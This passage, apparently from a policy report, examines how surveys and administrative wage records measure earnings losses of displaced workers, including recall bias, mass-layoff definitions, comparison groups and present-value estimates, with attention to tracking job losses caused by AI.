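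Farber's estimates are also averages, and losses differ widely among workers. In his analysis of pay changes, earnings fell about 34 log points more for workers who had held the lost job for more than 20 years than for similar workers who had held theirs for less than a year. The losses are concentrated among people with long tenure, which supports the Bureau's decision to report on them separately.

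The 12 percent loss for 2007–09 covers only people who were working full time in January 2010. They were just 35 to 40 percent of those who lost jobs in those years, so the estimate leaves out most of the damage from that recession. Farber gives this as one reason his estimated losses are smaller than those from administrative records, which include time without work and moves to part-time jobs. Weekly pay in a full-time job is closer to a wage rate than to total earnings.

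### One month or three years later

The Bureau's reemployment rate combines people who lost a job a few weeks before the interview with people who have had up to three years to find another.

Farber found that people who had lost jobs two or three years before the survey were about 20 percentage points more likely to be working than similar people who had lost them in the most recent year. Suppose 52 percent of recent job losers and 72 percent of earlier ones are working. The overall reemployment rate is 65 percent if a third of the losses are recent and 62 percent if half are, even though each group's rate is the same in both cases. A change in the timing of layoffs can therefore move the overall rate by more than the 0.4 points it moved between 2024 and 2026, or hide a real decline in workers' chances of reemployment.

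Interviewers record the year of the job loss but not the month. Researchers can therefore separate recent losses from older ones, but they can't distinguish a loss in January from one in December of the same year.

The survey's measure of time without work has a similar problem. Farber points out that since 1996, interviewers have asked how many weeks people went without work only if they found another job. Suppose three of five displaced workers found jobs after 4, 8 and 12 weeks, and the other two are still looking after 40. The survey would give an average of 8 weeks, but the average for all five is already about 21. If AI makes it much harder for some people to find any work, this measure will miss the worst cases. The same limits apply to the Goldman Sachs analysis of technology and job loss, which uses this survey.

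### Forgotten job losses

People forget some job losses by the time an interviewer asks, an error known as recall bias. Until 1992 interviewers asked about the previous five years. Evans and Leighton (1995), in *Retrospective Bias in the Displaced Worker Surveys*, estimated that the surveys of that period missed about a third of displaced workers. At that rate, a published total of 2 million would mean an actual total of 3 million. They also found that some demographic groups forget more job losses than others, which distorts comparisons between groups.

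The three-year window, in use since 1994, should reduce recall error but apparently has not removed it. In Farber's data, people always reported more job losses from the year just before the survey than from the earlier years, possibly because they had forgotten some of the older ones. He also suggests that people are more likely to remember the job losses that hurt them most. If so, the survey would count too few displaced workers and overstate the average harm from displacement.

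Changes to the survey make comparisons over long periods even harder. Farber (2005) notes that the wording of key questions has changed since 1984, so the same event might count as displacement in one round but not in another.

Oyer (2004), in *Recall bias among displaced workers*, analysed a survey of laid-off workers that was modelled on the supplement. The workers remembered several features of their old jobs accurately but slightly overstated their old pay, which makes their losses look a little larger. They also gave ambiguous explanations for why they had lost their jobs.

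### Matching answers to wage records

The best check on the survey is to compare workers' answers with the wages their employers reported to the government. *Estimating the "True" Cost of Job Loss* (2009), by von Wachter, Handwerker and Hildreth, did this by matching the supplement to California's wage records for 1991 to 2000. After the paper applied similar methods to both sources and corrected for errors in the pay that workers reported, the two estimates of lost earnings were similar, and both were significantly larger than the estimate from the survey alone. Errors in who reported a displacement suggest that even the corrected losses may be too low.

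The survey and the wage records disagreed much more about who had lost a job. *Reconsidering the Consequences of Worker Displacements* (Flaaen, Shapiro and Sorkin, 2017) summarises the California results. When people reported a displacement in the survey, the wage records also showed one only 23 percent of the time under the preferred definition. When the records showed an employer in distress, the workers reported a displacement at most 14 percent of the time.

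The 23 percent figure is low partly because the mass-layoff rule and similar definitions miss smaller cuts that a survey can catch. The 14 percent figure is more worrying. Some of the people who left the shrinking firms had quit for other jobs, but many others may have forgotten that they lost theirs.

Flaaen and colleagues tested this with another household survey, the Survey of Income and Program Participation, whose interviewers ask about the previous four months. In that survey, 55 percent of people who left during a mass layoff gave a reason connected with the employer's difficulties, compared with 14 percent in the California match. The samples and definitions differ, but Flaaen and colleagues think recall bias in the supplement explains the gap. A count of displaced workers from the supplement is best read as a minimum.

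### The changes that would help most

Linking every respondent to wage records would help most. It would replace remembered pay with recorded pay, reveal some forgotten job losses and let researchers follow people for years after the interview. It would also supply a comparison group of workers who kept their jobs. The California study shows that the match is possible. Flaaen and colleagues used an existing link between their survey respondents and wage records from 49 states and the District of Columbia. Those records cover more than 90 percent of payroll employment.

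The next most useful changes would cost little. Interviewers could ask for the month in which a job ended, and ask everyone, including those still looking for work, how long they had been without it. Together, the answers would let researchers compare people the same length of time after they lost their jobs, which an early signal requires.

Running the supplement every January would cost roughly another $500,000 a year on average, at the 2026 price. The longest wait between a job loss and a published result would fall from 31 months to 19. Successive rounds would also overlap more, which would help researchers measure how many people forget a job loss. They can already make one such comparison, between the number of people who reported a 2023 job loss in January 2024 and the number who reported one in January 2026. If the second number is much lower, the difference is a rough estimate of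 how many have forgotten.

Annual rounds would improve estimates less for small groups. To estimate the reemployment rate of displaced insurance workers to within 5 percentage points, the Bureau would need about 250 respondents, and it has about 24. The monthly survey regularly brings in new households, so the Bureau could ask the displacement questions in several months of the year and combine the results over several years. It could also group occupations by AI exposure, although the most exposed group would still be small.

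The survey could also ask whether AI took over the person's work, but the answers would need checking against other evidence. Oyer's results suggest that workers often don't know or can't say exactly why a job ended.

The Bureau has told the White House budget office, which approves federal surveys, that the 2028 questionnaire will be the same as the 2026 one. Unless the Bureau reopens that decision, interviewers could not ask any of the new questions before January 2030. Linking survey answers to wage records needs no new questions and could, in principle, begin with rounds the Census Bureau has already completed.

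## Estimating long-run losses from administrative records

Wage records don't show why workers left their jobs or what they would have earned by staying, so researchers have to estimate both. Most choose workers with stable jobs, find those who left during a mass layoff, pick comparison workers who stayed, estimate the earnings gap between the two groups for each year, and add up the gaps.

The procedure dates from a 1993 study of Pennsylvania workers by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*. The study combined quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1986 for 5 percent of the state's workers with records of each firm's number of employees. It followed 6,435 people who left shrinking firms between 1980 and 1986.

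### Choosing workers with stable jobs

Everyone in the Pennsylvania sample had worked for the same firm since at least 1974, so even those who lost their jobs in 1980 had about six years of tenure. People with long tenure seldom quit, so those who leave a shrinking firm were probably laid off. But long-tenure workers made up only about 18 percent of displaced workers nationally.

Jacobson and colleagues left out anyone born before 1930 to avoid mistaking early retirement for job loss. They also left out anyone with no recorded earnings for a full calendar year, which probably makes the estimated loss too small.

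Davis and von Wachter used records covering the whole country from 1974 to 2008 and required only three years of tenure. Losses were slightly smaller for men with three to five years in the job than for those with six or more. The shorter requirement therefore includes many more workers without changing the result much.

### Applying the mass-layoff rule

The next step is to decide which departures count as displacement. In yearly records, a worker has left an employer if he earned money there one year and none the next. Davis and von Wachter count him as displaced if the job was his main one and the firm meets four conditions:

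1. It had at least 50 employees two years earlier.
2. Employment fell by between 30 and 99 percent over those two years. The upper limit keeps out firms that seem to close only because their identification number changed.
3. The firm had not grown by more than 30 percent in the year before the two-year period.
4. A year after the departures, employment was still less than 90 percent of its starting level.

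The last two conditions exclude temporary swings. Suppose an insurer had 960 employees in 2023, 1,000 in 2024, 650 in 2026 and 700 in 2027. Its employment grew only 4 percent before falling 35 percent in two years, and in 2027 it was still 30 percent below its 2024 level. So long-tenured workers who earned money there in 2025 but not in 2026 count as displaced. Researchers can't check the fourth condition until they have the 2027 records, so the rule is too slow for an early warning.

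A change in a firm's identification number can look like a closure. In several years such changes affected well over 5 percent of employment in Pennsylvania, and without corrections the false closures would have outnumbered the real ones. As another safeguard, Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2022), in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss Across Countries*, drop any event in which more than 20 percent of the workers move together to the same new firm, since that suggests a merger or outsourcing.

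### Measuring the gap

The table shows average yearly earnings, in 1987 dollars, for Pennsylvanians who lost their jobs in the last quarter of 1981 and for people who stayed with one employer through 1986.

| | Displaced in late 1981 | Stayed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 average | $21,868 | $24,672 | $2,804 |
| 1981 | $20,258 | $25,200 | $4,942 |
| 1982 | $15,669 | $24,748 | $9,079 |
| 1986 | $19,759 | $27,767 | $8,008 |

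The displaced workers already earned $2,804 a year less in the 1970s, so the layoffs did not cause that part of the gap. By 1986 the gap had grown by about $5,200. This increase is the estimated loss, equal to 24 percent of the displaced workers' 1970s earnings.

This calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes the gap would have stayed at $2,804 if nobody had lost a job. Nobody can test that directly, but the gap was fairly constant in the years before the firms got into trouble.

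Comparing the displaced workers' pay in 1986 with their pay in 1981 would show a loss of only $499, because the comparison leaves out the raises they missed and starts from a year when their pay had already fallen.

### The fall in earnings before the layoff

By 1981 the gap was $2,138 wider than in the 1970s, although these workers did not leave until the last quarter of that year. Across the whole sample, displaced workers' earnings began to fall behind about three years before they left and were about $1,000 below the expected level in the final quarter before leaving.

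Struggling firms often cut overtime, lay people off temporarily or let wages fall behind inflation before they make permanent cuts. Jacobson and colleagues estimate that temporary layoffs explain about half of the early losses.

Estimates of earnings losses depend heavily on the base year. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, calculated that using only the year before separation as the baseline would have made their estimates nearly 50 percent smaller. They used earnings from more than five years before the layoff, and Davis and von Wachter went back seven or eight years. For someone who loses his job to AI in 2026, a 2025 baseline could understate the loss if software had already reduced his hours or bonus.

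Employers may also lay off people who have just had a bad year. If those workers' pay would have recovered anyway, the method overstates their losses for the first few years but not in the long run. If their performance was in lasting decline, the method overstates their losses permanently.

Studying mass layoffs reduces this problem, because an employer that cuts a third of its staff can't confine the cuts to its weakest workers. As a check, Jacobson and colleagues allowed each worker's pay to grow at its own rate, and the estimated loss rose slightly. Davis and von Wachter cite a test that compared everyone at shrinking firms, including those who kept their jobs, with everyone at other firms, and the results were very similar.

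### The event study

An event study extends the same comparison to every year before and after the job loss and to workers displaced at different times. Jacobson and colleagues used this equation:

*y*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *γ*ₜ + *β* *x*ᵢₜ + Σₖ *δ*ₖ *D*ᵏᵢₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

- *y*ᵢₜ is what worker *i* earned in period *t*, adjusted for inflation.
- *α*ᵢ is the worker effect, which covers everything permanent about him that influences his pay, such as schooling. It removes differences like the $2,804 gap.
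- *γ*ₜ is the period effect, which covers changes that affect everyone's pay in period *t*, such as a recession.
- *x*ᵢₜ stands for characteristics that change over time, here age and its square, with separate patterns for men and women. *β* measures how much they matter.
- *D*ᵏᵢₜ is a dummy variable. It equals 1 if worker *i* lost his job *k* periods before *t*, and 0 otherwise. A negative *k* means that the job loss is still to come.
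- *δ*ₖ is the average effect on earnings *k* periods after the job loss. These are the numbers researchers want.
- *ε*ᵢₜ is the error, which covers everything else, such as a one-off bonus.

Σₖ sums the terms over all values of *k*. All the dummies are zero for comparison workers, so their earnings help show how pay would have changed without a layoff.

Suppose the claims processor loses his job at the end of 2026 and each period is a year. In 2029, his dummy for *k* = 3 equals 1 and the others equal 0. If *δ*₃ is −$12,000, displaced workers earn on average $12,000 less in the third year after losing their jobs than they would have if they had kept them. Setting all the dummies to zero gives the counterfactual earnings.

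Researchers must leave out the dummies for some early period to have a baseline for measuring losses. Davis and von Wachter add a term that lets pay grow at different rates for high and low earners. An AI indicator would need a similar term, since workers in exposed occupations tend to be better paid and their pay may have been growing at a different rate.

In the fifth year after losing their jobs, displaced workers in Pennsylvania were still earning about $1,600 less per quarter than expected, a loss of roughly 25% of their 1979 pay. Their losses had barely shrunk since the third year.

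| Group | Loss in first year | Loss in fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| All displaced workers | 40% | 27% |
| Primary metals | 58% | 40% |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 43% | 29% |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 18% | 3% |
| Pittsburgh, 1982 (weak labour market) | 50% | 34% |
| Philadelphia, 1985 (strong labour market) | 28% | 19% |

Workers displaced from finance and insurance, such as claims processors, had by far the smallest earnings losses. The result is based on only 183 people, but Jacobson and colleagues offer two plausible explanations, that finance skills transfer easily between employers and that the industry was growing. AI could remove both advantages if every insurer adopts the same software.

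Manufacturing workers who found jobs in the same narrow industry were earning 17 percent less than expected in the fifth year, while those who left manufacturing were earning 38 percent less.

### Choosing the comparison workers

The comparison group in Pennsylvania contained only people who kept the same employer through 1986. Krolikowski (2017), in *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers*, argues that this restriction makes job loss look more damaging than it is.

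Comparing displaced workers with people who never lose a job can show a lasting earnings loss where none exists. Suppose everyone earns $60,000 a year while employed, and each year 15 percent of workers, chosen at random, lose their jobs, earn nothing that year and return to full pay the next. Losing a job costs one year's pay and has no lasting effect. But in every later year, 15 percent of the displaced workers lose a job again, so the group averages $51,000. The comparison group averages $60,000 because it includes only people who never lose a job. A researcher would wrongly report a permanent loss of $9,000 a year.

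Krolikowski instead compares workers displaced in a given year with everyone not displaced that year, including people who lose a job later. He tried both methods on the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed American households since 1968. Ten years after displacement, the estimated loss was about 25 percent with the usual comparison group and under 5 percent with his.

The choice between them depends on what causes the later job losses. In the survey, people who had lost one job had more than a 10 percent chance of losing another in each of the next couple of years, compared with an average of 4.5 percent for all workers. If the first layoff pushed them into less secure jobs, the later losses are part of its effect, and Krolikowski's method leaves them out. He estimates that even if the first layoff caused all the extra risk, the ten-year loss would be about 9 percent.

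Krolikowski's estimates probably don't apply to long-tenured workers, because his sample has no minimum tenure and counts people who were fired. The sample is also small, so the margins of error are wide. Davis and von Wachter used an intermediate comparison group of workers who stayed with their employer in the displacement year and the next two, but could lose their jobs after that. Krolikowski found that this approach gives results close to his own on the same survey data. In Social Security records, it still shows earnings losses of 10 to 20 percent after a decade.

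Other choices matter less individually, but their effects accumulate. For example, Davis and von Wachter's comparison group excludes people who quit or who left firms with smaller cuts. Including them would lower the estimated loss by about a quarter.

Jacobson and colleagues found that comparing displaced workers only with coworkers who kept their jobs lowers the estimated earnings loss by about 20 percent, because the earnings of people who stay at a shrinking firm also fall behind. If AI reduces pay for all claims processors, comparing those who lost their jobs with those who kept them would leave out that reduction.

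The comparison group for an indicator of earnings losses from layoffs should include workers who later lose their own jobs, because no job is permanent. The group should also be defined the same way every year. Otherwise, a change in method could look like a change in workers' losses.

### When layoffs happen in different years

Combining layoffs from different years in one regression can distort the estimated earnings losses. Suppose one group loses its jobs in 2015 and another in 2018, and everyone would otherwise have earned a steady $60,000 a year.

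| | 2017 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs in 2015 | $45,000 | $51,000 | +$6,000 |
| Lost jobs in 2018 | $60,000 | $45,000 | −$15,000 |

The 2018 group's true loss in 2019 is $15,000. If a researcher uses a single dummy for "after job loss" instead of one for each year, the 2015 group counts as "after" in both 2017 and 2019, so the regression uses it as a comparison group for the 2018 group. The 2015 group's recovery then looks like a raise that the 2018 group missed, and that comparison gives a loss of $21,000. If the 2015 group's earnings had still been falling, the comparison would have understated the loss.

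Separate dummies for each year since the job loss fix this error as long as losses follow the same path whenever the layoff happened. Jacobson and colleagues made that assumption, treating workers displaced in 1981 and 1982 as being in much the same position three years after their layoffs. The assumption fails if people who lose jobs in a recession do worse, and then even separate dummies can mix up the losses of workers displaced in different years.

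The safest approach is to estimate losses separately for each year of displacement. Davis and von Wachter do this and then average the results, although they pool three years of layoffs in each regression to include more workers. Flaaen and colleagues build a dataset for each quarter, with its own comparison workers, and then combine the datasets. Separate estimates suit AI because the technology is changing quickly, and people it displaced in 2024 may fare differently from those it displaces in 2028.

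### Adding up the losses

Researchers usually convert the yearly losses into a single present value. The formula is

present-value loss = Σₛ *L*ₛ / (1 + *r*)ˢ

where *L*ₛ is the loss in year *s* as a share of former pay and *r* is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which later losses count for less. With a rate of 5 percent, a 15 percent loss is worth 0.143 years of pay in the first year and 0.057 in the twentieth. The table adds up a steady 15 percent loss over different periods.

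| Years counted | Present-value loss, in years of former pay | Share of 20-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.41 | 22% |
| 5 | 0.65 | 35% |
| 10 | 1.16 | 62% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 100% |

A study that stops after three years therefore measures only 22 percent of the loss. It would also record the same loss for a worker who loses 15 percent for three years and then recovers fully, although the first worker loses more than four times as much in total.

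The discount rate is a judgement about how much future losses should count. At 3 percent, the 20-year loss rises to 2.23 years of pay and the three-year share falls to 19 percent. Davis and von Wachter use 5 percent but don't discount the first year. Doing the same here would raise every figure in the middle column by 5 percent and leave the shares unchanged.

One estimate of the present value of lost earnings uses measured losses for the first ten years after displacement and projected losses after that. The projection assumes that losses shrink at the average rate for earlier groups of displaced workers. A similar estimate for people displaced by AI would depend even more on projections.

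Men in the study lost an average of 1.71 years of their former pay, and much more if they lost their jobs when unemployment was high.

| National unemployment rate in year of job loss | Present-value loss, in years of former pay | Share of counterfactual earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 1.06 | 9.9% |
| 5% to under 6% | 1.56 | 10.9% |
| 6% to under 7% | 1.58 | 10.7% |
| 7% to under 8% | 2.07 | 14.4% |
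| 8% or more | 2.82 | 19.8% |

With the first two rows combined, men lost an average of 1.4 years of pay when unemployment was below 6 percent and 2.8 years when it was above 8 percent. For someone earning $60,000 a year, like the claims processor, the loss would range from about $64,000 in the best years to $169,000 in the worst.

Recessions mainly raise the initial loss, from 23 percent of former pay to 40 percent. After that, earnings recover at a similar pace in recessions and expansions.

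At the November 2026 unemployment rate of 4.0 percent, the table suggests a loss of about one year's pay for men displaced now. That estimate would be too low if hiring in AI-exposed occupations is much weaker than in the economy as a whole.

Women lost 1.5 years of pay on average, slightly less than men. Men in their thirties lost 1.2 years of pay over two decades, while those in their fifties lost 2.4 years of pay over one decade. Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025) found in *Adjusters and Casualties* that a small number of workers with catastrophic losses account for much of the average loss.

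### Comparing seven European countries

Estimates from different countries are hard to compare when researchers make different choices at each step. Earlier studies put the earnings loss five years after displacement at 23 percent in Denmark and 9 percent in Italy, which suggests that Danish workers fare worse.

Bertheau and colleagues used the same method on administrative records from seven countries. They studied workers aged 50 or younger with at least three years of tenure at workplaces of 50 or more employees. When a workplace shrank by 30 percent or more, they matched each worker who lost a job there with a similar worker of the same sex in the same industry. The table shows the results with this comparison group and with one limited to workers who stayed at the same workplace throughout.

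| Country | Loss after one year | Loss after five years | Five-year loss, comparison workers never leave | Fall in employment after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 18% | 12% | 25% | 4 points |
| Sweden | 20% | 11% | 20% | 4 points |
| France | 20% | 12% | 25% | 6 points |
| Austria | 39% | 22% | 36% | 9 points |
| Portugal | 35% | 24% | 27% | 17 points |
| Italy | 40% | 28% | 77% | 18 points |
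| Spain | 46% | 33% | 51% | 16 points |

When the same design was used for every country, Italian workers lost more than twice as much as Danish workers, the reverse of what the earlier studies suggested. The choice of comparison group affected the estimates almost as much as the country did. A stricter requirement for the comparison group doubled the estimates for Denmark and France and nearly tripled Italy's, but barely changed Portugal's.

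The main difference between southern and northern Europe is the share of displaced workers who don't find new work. Among workers displaced in 2010, 15 to 25 percent in Italy, Spain and Portugal still had no new job five years later, compared with under 10 percent in Denmark and Sweden.

Displaced workers who found work were paid less in every country, from about 4 percent less in Denmark to 17 percent in Spain. Moves to lower-paying employers explained at least a third of that wage loss everywhere, and all of it in Portugal, a much larger share than in Washington State. A government that uses another country's estimate could therefore badly misjudge both the size of the losses and their causes.

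### Testing the mass-layoff rule

All of these estimates rely on some version of the mass-layoff rule. Flaaen and colleagues tested its accuracy with their linked survey answers and wage records, for people who had held their jobs for at least a year at employers with 50 or more workers.

The mass-layoff rule captured only 28 percent of the workers who said they left because of a layoff, slack business, or the bankruptcy or sale of their employer. Coverage was highest for bankruptcies and sales, at 62 percent, and lowest for slack business, at 18 percent. True coverage is probably lower, because the test left out small employers.

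The rule looks more accurate when judged by the reasons people gave for leaving during a mass layoff. Of these people, 55 percent blamed the employer's difficulties, 17 percent said they had quit for another job and 28 percent gave other reasons, such as retirement. But many of those who quit may have done so because they saw the layoffs coming.

Flaaen and colleagues estimated how many departures were caused by a firm's contraction by comparing shrinking firms with stable ones. In a typical quarter, 0.7 percent of workers at stable firms quit for another job, compared with 2.1 percent at shrinking firms. If 0.7 percent would have quit anyway, the contraction caused two-thirds of these quits at shrinking firms. The same calculation gives 96 percent for workers who blamed the employer for their departure and 77 percent for those who gave other reasons. Overall, the contraction caused about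 85 percent of departures from shrinking firms.

This method assumes that the share of workers who would have left anyway is the same in shrinking and stable firms. Removing the other 15 percent hardly changed the estimated earnings losses, so the rule is a sound basis for estimating how much displaced workers lose, though a poor one for counting them.

### What the rule misses when AI cuts jobs

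None of the workers in these hypothetical examples would count as displaced under Davis and von Wachter's version of the rule.

| Employer | What happens | Why the rule misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer with 2,000 staff | Closes its claims department of 150 | Employment falls only 7.5% |
| Bank with 2,000 staff | Lays off 700 and hires 200 engineers | The net fall is 25% |
| Call centre with 1,000 staff | Cuts 10% of its staff every year for four years | Employment falls 19% over any two years, though 34% over four |
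| Translation agency with 40 staff | Lays off 20 | It had fewer than 50 employees |

Even layoffs big enough to make the news usually fall far below the 30 percent threshold. Flaaen and colleagues cite a study of layoffs at American public companies that the press reported between 1990 and 1995. The average layoff affected 8.7 percent of the company's workforce, and half affected less than 4.6 percent.

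Counting every long-tenured worker who leaves an employer would include many who leave by choice. In Pennsylvania, people who left firms without mass layoffs had earnings losses only half as large as those who left firms with them, and their earnings recovered within three to five years.

A longer window would capture the call centre, but also more people who left for unrelated reasons. When Flaaen and colleagues measured the contraction over two years instead of one, the share of departing workers who blamed the employer fell from 55 to 46 percent, and over four years it fell to 36 percent.

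Lowering the threshold looks more promising, but a statistical agency should repeat the test before relying on it. With a 5 percent threshold, the share who blamed the employer was 51 percent, only slightly lower than with the usual rule. However, the published percentages imply that the 5 percent threshold picked up fewer departures than the 30 percent one, which can't be right.

Measuring employment at each workplace instead of across the whole firm, as Bertheau and colleagues do, would help only if the insurer's claims processors worked in a separate building from its other staff.

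Matching wage records to records of unemployment benefits or severance pay would directly identify some small layoffs. In the same survey, 66 percent of people who received unemployment benefits after leaving a job said they left because of the employer's difficulties, and only 3 percent said they had quit for another job. Among people who received severance pay, the figures were 70 and 4 percent. Both kinds of record would miss many displaced workers, since most unemployed people never claim benefits and some employers pay no severance. Benefit records also overrepresent people who could not find work quickly, so losses estimated from them alone would be too high.

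Data on mass layoffs may be better for estimating how much each worker loses in a small layoff than for counting the workers affected. Among people who attributed their job loss to their employer's difficulties, those who left stable firms did somewhat worse afterwards than those who left in mass layoffs. One explanation is that an employer making a few cuts can choose its weakest workers, and other employers know this. If the same is true of AI layoffs, the usual estimates would slightly understate each worker's loss, while a count of mass layoffs would leave out most of the workers affected.

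## Choosing which loss to report

After an agency chooses its comparison workers, it has to decide which loss to publish. Its estimate of the loss for the same displaced workers can be 10 percent or 37 percent, depending on how it treats people who earned nothing.

### Years without earnings

Suppose an employer displaces ten people who earned $60,000 each and would have kept earning that amount. Two years later, seven have jobs that pay $54,000, two are looking for work and one has retired.

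| Who is included | Average earnings | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The seven with jobs | $54,000 | 10% |
| The seven with jobs and the two looking for work | $42,000 | 30% |
| All ten | $37,800 | 37% |

Many researchers publish something close to the first row. Wage records are blank for the jobseekers and the retiree, as well as for anyone who has moved to another state or become self-employed. Researchers who can't tell these people apart often drop everyone with a full calendar year without earnings, as Jacobson and colleagues did.

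Flaaen and colleagues linked wage records to survey answers, so they could see why people had left their jobs and whether they had looked for work afterward. Over 40 percent of the people who left jobs in their data later had a year with no recorded earnings, so the usual rule would drop them. Most of these people had left for reasons such as retirement, illness or family. But among those who blamed their employer's difficulties, 40 percent had looked for work during that year, compared with 6 percent of the others.

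Flaaen and colleagues then estimated the earnings loss three ways. Compared with the usual rule, counting every blank year as zero earnings raised the loss by about 15 percent of former pay. Counting only the jobseekers' blank years as zero put the loss about halfway between those two estimates, at roughly double the long-run loss under the usual rule. These results imply losses of very roughly 7 percent under the usual rule, 15 percent when only the jobseekers' blank years count as zero, and 22 percent when every blank year does.

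The choice between the two higher figures matters less when an agency knows why people left their jobs. Among workers who attributed their departure to their employer, counting blank years as zeros only for jobseekers gave almost the same loss as doing so for everyone, because few of these workers had left the labour force. An agency that can confirm a layoff from benefit or severance records can therefore count all blank years as zeros with little error.

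When the reason for zero earnings is unknown, a comparison group removes part of the problem, since some comparison workers also retire or fall ill. Athey, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, studied people who lost their jobs when Swedish workplaces closed. In the following year, 13 percent of them had no earnings, compared with 3 percent of similar workers elsewhere, so the closures account for about 10 of the 13 percentage points. This comparison works only if the agency keeps people with no earnings in both groups.

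Some people with no recorded earnings in a year did work that year. In the American data, 30 percent of the people who blamed their employer for their job loss and had a blank year told interviewers they had worked during it. Some had jobs with relatives or in government, and about a third worked part time. Those who reported any pay averaged only about $4,500 a quarter, but counting it as zero still overstates the loss. Tax returns that show self-employment income would correct some of these cases.

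For AI displacement, leaving out people with no earnings is the more serious mistake. If demand for an occupation falls everywhere, more people will go a full year without work, and the usual rule will drop them from the average. The main published figure should include them. A second figure without them would show how much of the loss comes from people who did find work.

### Earnings or hourly pay

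Average hourly pay can rise when low-paid workers fail to find new jobs, because it covers only people who have jobs. This composition effect makes hourly pay a less reliable measure of what a displaced worker's skills are now worth than it appears.

Comparing each worker with his own former pay avoids that error but still leaves out anyone without a job. Athey and colleagues point out that displaced workers who find jobs are a selected group, so they no longer match the comparison workers even if the two groups were well matched before the layoff. The study therefore uses yearly earnings, counting years without earnings as zero.

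Hourly pay is still useful for explaining a loss. Washington is the only state that uses hours worked to decide who qualifies for unemployment benefits, so its employers report them. Lachowska and colleagues followed 2,690 Washington workers who had held their jobs for at least six years and lost them between 2008 and 2010. All had claimed unemployment benefits at some point. The researchers compared them with 13,290 people who had also claimed benefits, usually during a short temporary layoff, but stayed with the same employer through 2014.

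Earnings are hours multiplied by hourly pay, so the split is easiest in logarithms, where the two parts add up:

Δ ln(earnings) = Δ ln(hours) + Δ ln(hourly pay)

Here Δ is the change relative to the comparison group, measured in log points.

| Time since job loss | Earnings | Hours | Hourly pay | Share of loss from hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | −55 | −42 | −13 | 76% |
| Five years | −16.4 | −4.7 | −11.5 | 29% |

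A worker who would have worked 2,000 hours a year at $30 an hour instead works about 1,910 hours at $26.70, based on the five-year figures, and earns about $51,000 rather than $60,000. He has regained almost all of his hours, but his hourly pay has hardly recovered since the first quarter.

The split between hours and hourly pay is less certain than the total earnings loss. In a 2017 draft by Lachowska and colleagues, the summary attributed 60 percent of the five-year loss to hours and 40 percent to hourly pay, but the body gave 45 and 55 percent. The revised draft gives about 30 and 70 percent, and the published article also describes lower hourly pay as the main cause. Both drafts put the five-year earnings loss at about 16 percent. An agency that had published the split from the 2017 summary would have told officials that hours were the larger problem.

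The revised split also depends on Lachowska and colleagues' decision to drop anyone who went a full calendar year without earnings in Washington. The 70 percent therefore describes people who kept working in the state. Including people who never found another job would raise the share of the loss that comes from lost hours.

In Sweden, Athey and colleagues found that lower pay in the new job mattered mainly for workers with middling losses. The workers with the largest losses lost most of their earnings because they were out of work, often for years. An indicator based on hourly pay would therefore miss much of the harm to these workers.

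### The old employer's pay premium

If displaced workers lose earnings mainly because they leave high-paying employers, an agency could estimate the loss by looking up where each person works now. Whether that would work depends on how much of the loss researchers can trace to the change of employer.

They estimate each employer's premium from workers who change jobs, using this equation:

ln *w*ᵢⱼₜ = *α*ᵢ + *ψ*ⱼ + *θ*ₜ + *u*ᵢⱼₜ

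- *w*ᵢⱼₜ is what worker *i* earns at employer *j* in year *t*.
- *α*ᵢ covers whatever the worker takes with him from job to job, such as general skill.
- *ψ*ⱼ is the employer's premium, the extra it pays to everyone.
- *θ*ₜ covers changes that affect everyone's pay that year.
- *u*ᵢⱼₜ is the error.

Suppose people who move from insurer A to insurer B usually gain 10 percent in pay, and people who move the other way lose 10 percent. Insurer B's pay premium is then 10 percentage points higher than A's. If a claims processor loses his job at B and takes one at A for 25 percent less pay, about 10 points of the cut come from the difference in premiums and 15 from something else.

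Lachowska and colleagues estimated the pay premiums of employers across Washington and tracked how these changed for displaced workers. After five years, lost premiums explained 17 percent of the fall in hourly pay but only 9 percent of the fall in earnings. Losing a good match with an employer explained 57 percent of the fall in hourly pay, and other factors, such as lost seniority, explained the remaining 26 percent.

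Lachowska and colleagues sorted employers into five groups by premium. The 30 percent of displaced workers who moved to a lower group took a pay cut of about 29 log points within two years, and the lower premium explained almost two-thirds of it. But a typical displaced worker who moved to an employer with the same premium took a cut of about 17 log points. People who changed jobs without being displaced took almost no cut when the premium stayed the same.

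For Germany, by contrast, Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining in 2018 attributed almost the entire loss to premiums, according to Lachowska and colleagues. Hanushek and colleagues report that the 2023 version of that work attributes nearly half of the fall in pay to premiums. Their own estimate for Germany is about 40 percent.

Estimates for Ohio fall between those for Washington and Germany. *The Firm's Role in Displaced Workers' Earnings Losses* covers people displaced from 2002 to 2008, whose long-run earnings were 22 percent lower. The published version attributes a quarter of that loss to premiums. In the 2019 working paper, the share ranged from 16 to 24 percent, depending on the method.

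| Place and years of job loss | What fell | Share explained by lost premiums |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2008–10 | Earnings | 9% |
| Ohio, 2002–08 | Earnings | 25% |
| Washington, 2008–10 | Hourly pay | 17% |
| Germany, 2000–05 (Hanushek and colleagues) | Daily pay | About 40% |

The percentages for earnings and for pay are not comparable, because earnings also fall when people work less. Even on the same measure, the German share is more than twice Washington's. Lachowska and colleagues concluded that differences in samples or equations did not explain the gap with the 2018 German result. They speculate that formal occupational training in Germany makes it easier for workers to take their skills to a new employer, so less of the drop comes from losing a particular job.

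Athey and colleagues add evidence that employer premiums can't fully explain the losses. When a workplace closes, everyone there loses the same premium. Yet among workers displaced in the same closure, the tenth with the largest predicted losses lost 40 percent of their earnings in the first year, while the tenth with the smallest lost 12 percent.

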